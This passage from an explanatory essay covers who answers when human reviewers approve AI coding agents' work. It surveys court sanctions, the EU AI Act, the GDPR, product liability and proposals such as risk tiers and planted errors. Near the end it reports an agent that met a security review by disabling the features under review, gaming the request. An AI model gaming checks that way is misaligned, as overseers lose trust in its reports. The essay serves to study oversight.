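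The consequences became harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, publicly reprimanded three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow over invented citations in filings, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She considered fines too weak a deterrent. One of the lawyers had added the citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Another led the practice group, and his name was on the filings although he had not checked the citations. Manasco did not sanction the firm because she found that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misconduct.

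These penalties fell on people who could have prevented the problem, so they are much easier to justify than blaming the shop's reviewer for the double payments. They also give other lawyers a reason to look up each case in a database before they sign.

Another advantage courts have over most workplaces is that the opposing side has the motive and skill to check filings. Avianca's lawyers wanted to find weaknesses in the passenger's filing and knew where to look. The shop's customers had good reason to want the payment change to work, but they could not inspect it before it charged them.

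Even in court, checking is not always this easy. An AI tool may cite a real case but misstate what the judge decided, and someone has to read the decision to find that error. Lawyers also don't read every document they use software to sort. In the Cigna lawsuit, the two sides agreed in advance on a method for technology-assisted document review, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages. When there is too much material for anyone to read, each side can still realistically check the agreed method.

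### How often this happens

Like the reports of mishandled files that Zhong and colleagues collected, these cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often human checks fail. Ten outages would be alarming if agents had made 1,000 changes, but much less so if they had made ten million. Amazon told the *Financial Times* it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To show that they weren't more common, Amazon would have to publish failure rates with and without AI for changes of similar difficulty.

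Uber's cameras could have shown how often its operators looked away without hitting anyone, but the company rarely checked the recordings, so even it may not have known whether Vasquez's behaviour was unusual. Courts mostly learn about invented citations when an opponent or a judge tries to look them up. Nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed, and court lists of sanctions don't include lawyers who check every citation and remove the false ones before filing.

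Cigna's case is somewhat different because the 1.2-second average covered hundreds of thousands of claims. If the internal figures are accurate, the average is good evidence that fast approval was routine in that process, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. The congressional committee cited figures for a different Cigna programme, in which patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80 per cent of those appeals.

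Applying that success rate to PxDx would be risky, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Suppose patients appealed 5 per cent of denials and won 80 per cent of those appeals. At least 4 per cent of all denials would then be mistakes, but the share could be as high as 99 per cent, because nobody would have examined the 95 per cent that went unchallenged. To narrow that range, someone would have to take a random sample of all denials, whether or not patients had appealed, and give a doctor enough time to read the files.

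## What the law asks of the human approver and of the firm

Judge Drozd had only the wording of insurance plans to rely on when he held that a decision is not a medical director's own just because the director pushed a button. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly requires human oversight of certain AI systems. Its requirements bind the companies that make and use those systems, but place no duty on the individual who does the checking.

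### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule on oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

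- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

This list covers expertise, evidence and the power to refuse, but not time. Article 14 sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee, although a court might decide that someone given nine minutes for work that needs an hour cannot "effectively" oversee a system.

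The reference to automation bias unusually brings a concept from psychology into a statute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines its legal implications and describes responsibility for reducing the bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provision requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. Explaining the bias did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students, so a provider could explain it well and still leave overseers likely to miss whatever the system does not flag.

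Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks are sensible, since Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

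The Act, as quoted by the German electrical engineering association VDE, defines a deployer as a person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". If these rules applied at the shop, they would bind the employer rather than the reviewer. A freelancer who used such a system for her own business could be both deployer and overseer.

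The requirement for "support" is the one most likely to cover time for review. An authority that gives a qualified caseworker 300 files a day has met the requirement for competence but has arguably not supported her. It would also need evidence of what she was able to do. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists poor documentation of oversight as a common gap and reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

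EU legislators have postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Authorities will be able to fine companies that break the rules, but the Act gives the people harmed no right to compensation.

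Annex III does not list software development, so a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it writes code. IAPP explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, its function and how people use it. The caseworker who approves an agent's recommendation to refuse a benefit is probably covered, because the annex includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. A program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk, but a coding agent that helps to build it does not become high-risk as a result. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not require the shop to give its reviewer more time or better training.

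### When a person's involvement counts

An approval given without real review may have no legal effect under an older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually demand that a human intervene.

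Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". Oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would fail that test. So would a caseworker who reads only the agent's summary of the file, however carefully she reads it.

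In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the lender's choice counted as the decision, both companies could avoid the rule, because the agency would have decided nothing and a person at the lender would have made the final choice.

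The judgment does not establish how much independent thought the person at the bank must contribute. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. That is good evidence that the score decides the outcome, but not conclusive, since a careful lender might also refuse most people with very poor scores.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had to show that its staff had done something meaningful, which is difficult for a company that has kept only a list of approvals.

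Article 22 covers decisions about individuals. Merging a payment change is not such a decision, so the shop's customers cannot use Article 22 to challenge the reviewer's approval.

### Suing the reviewer

The customers who paid twice can claim the second payment back because the shop was not owed it. They usually do not have to prove that anybody was careless, and their claim does not depend on who approved the change.

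Claims for the consequences are harder. Suppose the second charge emptied one customer's bank account, so her rent payment failed and she had to pay $90 in late fees. If the shop refuses to cover them, she might sue the reviewer for negligence. *AB 316*, a California Legislature bill analysis, summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. The customer would have to show that the reviewer owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the loss.

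The duty is doubtful because the loss is purely financial. Many courts restrict negligence claims when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, because one mistake can cost very many people money. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost trade after a gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage.

A court would judge the reviewer against a reasonably careful person doing the same work. Inexperience is a weaker excuse in law than in moral philosophy. In a 1971 English case, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. A reviewer who had never worked with payments might likewise fail the legal test even if she did her best.

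The claim would probably fail on causation anyway, because a careful approver would have approved the change too. That is also why it was hard to blame a careless approver for the double payments. The shop, which has more money, is a better target for a claim.

### Suing the employer

An employer can be liable in two ways that people often confuse. One is vicarious liability for an employee's wrong. The customer must first prove that wrong, so the shop is not vicariously liable if the reviewer was not negligent. The shop cannot be vicariously liable for the agent either, because the agent is neither an employee nor a legal person and so cannot itself commit a legal wrong.

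The second way is to show that the shop itself was careless. It let an agent rewrite payment code, tested the result with a stand-in that never responded late, and gave the reviewer nine minutes for each change. The customer would not have to prove that the reviewer did anything wrong, and a careful reviewer's testimony would help her. Economists have a further reason to hold the shop liable, since it can pay for a specialist and the reviewer cannot. But the difficulty over purely financial loss remains, so the customer with the late fees may do better to rely on her contract with the shop, if its terms allow.

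After paying, the employer might try to recover the money from the reviewer. English law allows this in principle. In 1957, the House of Lords let an employer recover from a lorry driver who had negligently injured a colleague, although insurers later agreed not to pursue most such claims. California's Labor Code, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct consequence of doing their jobs.

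German courts divide the loss by degree of fault. An employee usually pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and often the whole loss for gross negligence. A German reviewer who overlooked a subtle fault would probably owe nothing, but one who approved payment code without opening it could be liable if reading it would have prevented the loss. None of these rules stops an employer from disciplining a reviewer, so one who owes nothing may still lose her job.

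### Product liability

The shop might also want the vendor to pay, but its contract will usually make that difficult. Someone outside the contract may have a better claim under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were at fault.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends this liability to software. It covers AI systems, as well as software that people use over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, or information, which includes "the mere source code of software".

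The Directive still does not cover the double payments, because a customer who has lost only money has no claim under it, however defective the agent was. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property does not count if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, and data does not count if it is used for professional purposes at all, even if its owner also used it privately. The Directive also excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination on their own, without one of the listed kinds of damage.

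Suppose instead that the shop also prints photo albums, and a change written by the agent erases customers' uploaded family pictures. The Directive covers lost personal data, but it is still unclear which product was defective. The vendor could argue that its agent supplied source code, which is not a product, and that the harm came from the shop's own program. The Directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so the shop might be liable for that program even if it was not at fault. The shop would probably reply that customers were using a printing service, and the Directive does not apply to services as such. Courts will have to settle both points.

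Suppose a court did find the agent defective. The reviewer's failure to catch the error would not help the vendor, because the Directive does not allow a manufacturer's liability to the injured person to shrink when a third party's act or omission also contributed. Several other provisions point in the same direction:

- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the output may contain mistakes is not enough.
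- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. An inattentive reviewer seems just as foreseeable.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- No contract can limit liability towards the injured person, although the vendor's cap may still apply between the vendor and the shop.

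The rule about unexpected behaviour nearly resolves Matthias's lift example, in which the manufacturer said that the system had changed its own settings since the sale. Under the Directive, that defence would fail if the lift injured someone, but it would still succeed against the executive who missed his meeting, because he lost only an opportunity.

A careless approval could matter in only a few places in the Directive. One is the rule that a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was at fault. A self-employed photographer whose assistant approved an agent's work without reading it might therefore receive less for her lost holiday pictures.

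Even successful claimants may not get much. Under the Directive, losing data that a customer can restore from a backup at no cost is not a material loss, and family pictures may have almost no market value. National law determines whether the owner can also claim for distress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Germany's draft allowed such claims under its general rules of civil law.

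### Evidence and national laws

A customer who has never seen an agent's logs would find it hard to prove that the agent was defective. The Directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The European Union's lawmakers added that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty.

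These powers help only if the evidence still exists. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. GitHub keeps the results of automated checks for a much shorter time.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence would not protect the maker of an agent that re-sent payments without a label, since programmers have known about that danger for years. It could matter more for a strange failure that appears only when several agents work together. Countries can exclude the defence. According to Freeman and colleagues, Finland's draft does so, while Germany, the Netherlands and seven others keep it, some with exceptions.

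The Directive applies to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction fixed a drafting error that had excluded products first sold on that day. Products already on the market stay under the old rules from 1985, so both sets of rules will apply in parallel for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The start date is awkward for software that changes every month, because the Directive treats a substantial modification as a new product. An agent launched in 2025 may therefore come under the new rules after a major update, but probably not after a minor one.

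A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken only first steps, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

Germany published its act on 27 October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the act adds a power for courts to order disclosure from third parties that are not being sued, such as suppliers and software companies, which could help when records are missing. A platform that hosts a company's code might therefore have to hand over its logs, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. If a third party discloses nothing, however, the court does not presume a defect.

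Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government had indicated that it would meet the 9 December deadline. The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country passes its law, someone there who loses data to a defective agent may have to rely on the older rules, under which it was unclear whether software counted as a product.

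The United Kingdom may follow. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

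The European Commission had planned a second directive for claims that do depend on fault. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

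Losing the directive matters most to people with financial losses, because product liability does not cover such losses. But the directive might not have helped the shop's customers much. According to the proposal's introduction, it did not need to cover harm caused by a human assessment followed by a human act when the AI had only provided information or advice, because claimants could trace such harm to a person in the ordinary way.

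The shop might have used an approval to argue that the agent only proposed the payment change and that the reviewer's decision put it into effect. If this argument had succeeded, customers would have lost the presumption because of an approval that did nothing to protect them. A court might have rejected the argument, since the agent wrote the code that charged the customers, but the drafters assumed that a person who acts on advice has really assessed it.

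### California and the autonomous machine

California bars defendants from making the opposite argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, set out in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

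Air Canada tried something similar after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer before the passenger read it, so the tribunal did not have to consider a human reviewer's responsibility.

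The law firm Baker Botts calls California's prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to compensation, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and can present evidence that others were at fault.

The last of these is a problem for reviewers. If the shop's customers sued the vendor, the vendor could not blame the agent's autonomy under the statute, but it could blame the shop and the person who approved the change. That reviewer might also count as someone who "used" the agent, in which case she could not blame its autonomy either. The statute would still let her argue that she could not have foreseen the fault, which is a better defence.

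No reported judgment appears to have divided compensation between a company and an employee who approved its AI agent's work. This is unsurprising because agents have only recently begun to write so much code, companies often settle, and claimants have little reason to sue the employee. The closest rulings concern lawyers who signed filings containing invented citations. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the firm as well as the lawyers, but the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* did not penalize the firm. These penalties were for misleading a court, so they are poor guides to what a reviewer would owe for a fault she could not have found.

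### When the law protects the person in the seat

Unlike most of these rules, the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance when the human is not to blame. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in an authorised self-driving car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While the car drives itself, this person does not commit an offence through the way it drives. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

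The protection applies only if the authorities have authorised the car as self-driving. To qualify, the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in order to step in immediately. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the person needs to take over, the car must issue a request that they can perceive and give them enough time to respond. Once that time runs out, they are responsible as a driver again.

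Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured when an automated car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. So an injured pedestrian does not have to wait while the manufacturer and the person in the seat argue about what happened.

Rafaela Vasquez would not have qualified for this immunity, because Uber's test car needed constant watching. The British rule requires the authorities to decide whether a car needs a supervisor, and it protects the person in the seat only if the car does not need one. A code reviewer has no comparable protection. Her employer can tell her that the agent is reliable enough for her to approve twenty changes an afternoon, and still treat her as the safeguard when one fails.

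The Act is not fully in operation, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. The immunity covers only driving-related criminal offences, so it would not stop an employer from dismissing someone over a crash.

### Who is still not covered

The table below shows how the new EU rules would treat different losses if a court found the vendor's agent defective and national law was in place.

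| Who lost out | What they lost | Claim against the vendor under the Directive | Other possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer charged twice | The second payment | No, the loss is purely financial | A refund from the shop |
| The same customer | Late fees after her rent payment failed | No, for the same reason | Her contract with the shop |
| A customer without a backup | Family pictures | Yes | Her contract with the shop, or data protection law |
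| A self-employed photographer | Pictures taken for clients | No, she used the data for work | Her contract with the shop |
| The shop | Refunds and lost sales | No, it is not an individual | Its contract with the vendor, up to any cap |
| A person refused a benefit | Income | No, the loss is purely financial | An appeal, or the GDPR |

Most of these people have some other remedy, but some of the remedies are weak. The photographer may have accepted terms that limit what the shop owes her if it loses her files. The shop may recover only a small part of its losses from the vendor. The person refused a benefit can appeal, but must first realise that the decision was wrong, and in the Cigna case the company expected very few patients to appeal.

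The landlord who received his rent late is in the weakest position. He has no contract with the shop or the vendor, his loss is purely financial, and a court would probably find that nobody at the shop owed him a duty of care. He can charge his tenant a late fee, which moves the loss to someone who did nothing wrong.

Customers may also lose money if the shop goes bankrupt before it refunds the double payments, because they become creditors alongside its suppliers and its bank. Those who paid by card may be able to get their money back through the card company, but those who paid by bank transfer may recover only part of it. The Directive encourages but does not require countries to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, and such compensation would not cover double payments.

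## Proposals for matching accountability to the ability to check

Compensation comes after a loss, and some people, such as the landlord, may never receive any. Before a change takes effect, an organisation can give the reviewer a fair chance of finding the fault, or hold someone with more control accountable instead. Some developers have stopped reading their agents' code and rely on tests and other automatic checks.

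### Fewer changes and a better second reader

Cheong and colleagues suggest limiting agents' pull requests to a size that one reviewer can read. They would also require a second reviewer for any change involving a choice that the team has barred agents from making alone. The agent would have to list every choice its instructions left open. At the shop, that list might have included the decision to resend a request after ten seconds, and someone might then have asked whether the first request could still go through.

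The shop would also have to limit the number of changes, because a size limit does not shorten the queue. If the reviewer can check twelve a day, agents could stop opening pull requests once twelve are waiting. It would then be fair to hold her accountable for faults she could have seen, and her manager accountable if he raised the limit without adding reviewers.

The case for these limits rests mostly on arithmetic. Cheong and colleagues drew their suggestions from philosophical writing about AI agents in general, and they note that nobody has tested the suggestions with software teams. A size limit can also backfire if a developer splits one risky change into five harmless-looking pieces, because no reviewer then sees how the pieces interact.

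A second reviewer helps only if she is likely to notice something the first one misses. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more often than inexperienced ones. The shop should therefore send payment changes to a payments engineer rather than to whoever is free.

Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, recommends a similar rule for files that control automated workflows. He cites a June 2026 incident at the data company Snowflake. A change that listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as co-author removed a safeguard on text that strangers could type into a form. Five days later, a security firm's agent used the gap to obtain a token that let it read internal projects. Goldsmith blames a reviewer for trusting a change labelled as a fix, but his account does not establish how anyone reviewed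 it.

Rules like this depend on someone knowing in advance where the danger is, and a risky edit may be outside the protected files. Goldsmith also offers a script that blocks a bot's changes if they remove lines containing words such as "sanitize" or "escape", but an equally dangerous change with different wording would pass.

How well a person can check an agent's individual actions depends heavily on what the approval request shows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends fresh approval from the owner before payments, deletions and deployments. The request should show the exact operation, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, because a bare "allow this action?" doesn't tell the person what they are authorising. A clear request would help someone about to delete a working environment, as at Amazon, but it would not have helped with the payment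 change, because an accurate description of that change could still have given no hint of the fault.

### Sorting changes by risk

Nobody can approve every step attentively for long, so some frameworks reserve approval for the steps that matter most. The voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026, advises organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, for example before irreversible actions, and to audit whether the oversight works. Experts who met in Singapore that May for an exchange on AI safety said that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

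In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for regulated industries such as banking. Before an agent starts work, software sorts the task into one of three tiers. The tier depends on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the company could reverse the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is. The table gives Kang's central assumptions about each tier.

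| Tier | Typical change | What a person does | Share of changes | Speed compared with no oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for approving loans | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the deployment | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | A customer's banking app | Approves the deployment | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | Internal tools | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem | 70% | 98% |

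The weighted average is 91 per cent. It falls to 84 per cent under Kang's more cautious assumptions and rises to 97 per cent under the more optimistic ones. Kang had no data from a company using the scheme, so all three figures combine guesses.

Tiers save reviewers a lot of work. With 48 changes a day, these shares would put about five in Tier 1, ten in Tier 2 and 33 in Tier 3. If each approval takes 20 minutes, and Tier 1 changes need two approvals, Tier 2 changes one and Tier 3 changes none, the total is 400 minutes a day instead of 960. A reviewer with 240 minutes still couldn't keep up, so the shop would need a second reviewer or fewer changes.

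The scheme records who approved the change in Tiers 1 and 2, and in Tier 1 it also records the reasons. It names no reviewer in Tier 3. Kang holds that the institution remains responsible for code regardless of who wrote it, but a forum that wanted to question an individual about a Tier 3 change would have to find whoever decided that this kind of change needed no reviewer.

That decision can easily be wrong. One of Kang's examples of a Tier 3 task is adding "retry logic" (code that tries again after a failure) to an internal testing pipeline. The shop's payment change was also retry logic, but there a second attempt could charge a customer twice. Kang concedes that the scheme can fail if the information about a task is wrong and the software assigns it high confidence.

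The published procedure can also give a riskier change weaker oversight, which Kang claims never happens. The software puts customer-facing changes in Tier 2 before it checks how certain the classification is or whether the code connects directly to a function that needs Tier 1. An uncertain classification or a direct connection therefore moves an internal change to Tier 1 but leaves a customer-facing change in Tier 2. The shop's payment change would go to Tier 2 unless someone had listed payments as a Tier 1 function. In Tier 2, a person would approve it after the agent had written and tested it, much as the reviewer did.

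Kang would also let a type of change move to a less strict tier after at least 20 consecutive deployments without problems, provided that reviewers reject fewer than 5 per cent and a compliance team agrees. If one change in 50 has a serious fault, there is a 67 per cent chance that 20 in a row will have none. A low rejection rate adds little evidence of safety, since careless reviewers also reject few changes.

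### Keeping reviewers able to object

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skills that supervision requires, because they get less practice at the work itself. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that operators of automated systems lose the skills they will need when the automation fails.

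One proposal is for reviewers to regularly do the underlying task without AI, and for companies to rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. For example, a reviewer at a shop might write a small change to its payment code herself every month. This would maintain the skills she already has but would not make her a payments specialist.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and to remove targets that reward volume, like the one at the company He and colleagues studied. Full separation is hard in a small company, where everyone gains from a release. The shop could at least have someone other than the release manager assess her work.

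Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Such evidence takes time to collect. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. At one planted error a day, even that rough estimate would take four working weeks, and the company would have to keep the errors she missed from reaching customers.

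Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to recognise planted faults instead of looking for real ones. Their paper argues for combining such measures but does not test the combination on people who supervise agents.

Planted errors could also help an organisation follow a proposal in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The paper surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

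Under Green's proposal, an institution that wants to rely on human oversight must first show that it works. A manager at the shop could not name the reviewer as a safeguard until a trial had shown how many payment faults people like her catch in nine minutes. The trial would be little use if the manager planted only easy faults, and a private company has no public review to prevent this. The company would also have to repeat the trial as agents, workloads and staff changed.

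### Holding someone else to account

Romanchuk and Bondar suggested making people answerable for batches or whole systems instead of individual changes. The shop could name a payments engineer as the owner of its payment system. She would answer for how the system behaves over a year, whoever wrote or approved each change, and she could investigate problems that can't be seen in any single diff. This arrangement works only if she has the power to stop agents and the money for better tests. Otherwise, she would be in a moral crumple zone like the reviewer's and would have to answer for more failures.

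The executive who sets the volume of work and the number of reviewers has that power. *Recursive Governance* (2026) shows how a financial firm might involve senior people. The head of a business line scores the most harm an agent's output could cause, from 1 to 10, and the Chief Risk Officer or a delegate countersigns the score. This puts names on a decision about risk before anything fails, but a risk officer with 200 scores to countersign could approve them unread. A better version for the shop would have the executive also sign the number of changes per reviewer, which he can check without reading code.

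British banking has applied this kind of responsibility since 2016. Banks must name the senior managers in charge of important areas, and regulators can penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system, because he had not made sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The case shows that a regulator can hold an executive to account for relying too much on others' work, but one fine is not enough evidence that the rule prevents failures.

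Engineers have reason to want such a rule. Seemann (2026), in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, warns fellow programmers that blame usually falls on someone near the bottom of an organisation. He cites James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. But Liang had admitted helping to develop the software that cheated the tests, so his case is weak evidence of the risk to someone who unknowingly approves a fault.

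Strict liability would encourage the firm to prevent harm wherever it can do so more cheaply than anyone else, but only if it expects to pay. Insurance can spread the loss, but Entrepreneur's *AI Is Writing More Code Than Humans Can Review* reports that the largest framework for American commercial policies has excluded harms from generative AI's output since January. Each insurer can decide whether to adopt the exclusion. A small firm without insurance might go bankrupt before it compensated anyone, and a larger one might pay and then quietly dismiss the reviewer.

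An organisation could give reviewers who must decide about a change the same day a third option besides approving or rejecting it, which is to record that they could not check it and why. The reviewer's manager would then have to find a specialist, reduce the scope of the change or approve it in their own name. The organisation would promise not to penalise reviewers for honest entries.

Aviation offers a partial precedent. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to disclose problems that nobody else saw. No comparable evidence exists for code reviewers, and a company might punish them in ways that are hard to prove, such as a poor appraisal. Some reviewers might also say they cannot check a change in order to avoid difficult work. A manager could detect this by asking another reviewer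 with the same experience and time to try a few of those changes.

### Relying on tests instead of reading

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a widely read book on making code easy for people to read. On 23 July 2026 he announced that he did not read any of the code his agents wrote, saying that this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, he placed the agents under "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and measures of code quality.

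*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes how programmers quickly took sides. Some insisted on reading every line, while others considered reading code a bad habit. *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (Noqta, 2026) quotes Martin comparing AI to a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Programmers do not check a compiler's output, and Martin had learned to trust a properly constrained AI "within limits".

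Comparing an agent to a compiler is only partly convincing, because a compiler translates something a programmer has already stated precisely, whereas an agent often has to fill in what the programmer left out. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, likens the agent to a competent subcontractor who doesn't know the business and guesses wherever the specification has gaps. He therefore puts his effort into the specification. An agent derives tests from it before writing any code, and a script runs them so that no AI model decides whether they passed. Bouchery accepts that the results are only as reliable as the tests.

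One of Martin's constraints is mutation testing, which checks how well tests catch errors. A program introduces small errors into the code and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they have missed the error. *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that this method exposed a flaw that would have let attackers drain a financial protocol's funds, and that ordinary measures of test coverage had missed. The firm was announcing its own tools, but the method is well suited to finding weak tests.

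It would probably not have found the shop's fault. The program might have changed the ten-second wait to a hundred, and a good test would have detected the change. But the code did not label repeated requests, so the program had no label to remove, and the stand-in for the payment company never answered late. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes a similar limit in trials where agents wrote tests before code, in which the agents did not implement behaviour they had not written a test for. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, calls automated testing "problematic" when agents write both the code and its tests.

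Agents can also satisfy a constraint in ways nobody wanted. Willison (2026) describes a game developer who asked an agent to fix the problems found in a security review, and the agent turned off the insecure features. Willison doubts that this style of development would work where mistakes do more harm. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a compromise for less serious rules about code quality. The agent may suppress a warning or slightly raise a limit, but each exception stays visible, so a person can review the exceptions without reading everything else.

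Leaving code unread is easier to defend in some projects than in others. Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, rarely reviews the code of a tool that analyses computer commands, and attributes this to a narrow task, strong verification and quick feedback, which he says most projects lack. The payment change had slow feedback, as its fault stayed hidden for three weeks. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, still reads code but deliberately chooses where to rely on constraints instead. Goldsmith would leave agents' work unread where people can reverse the result or an automatic check can block it, and would require a person or such a check to review every payment before it is made.

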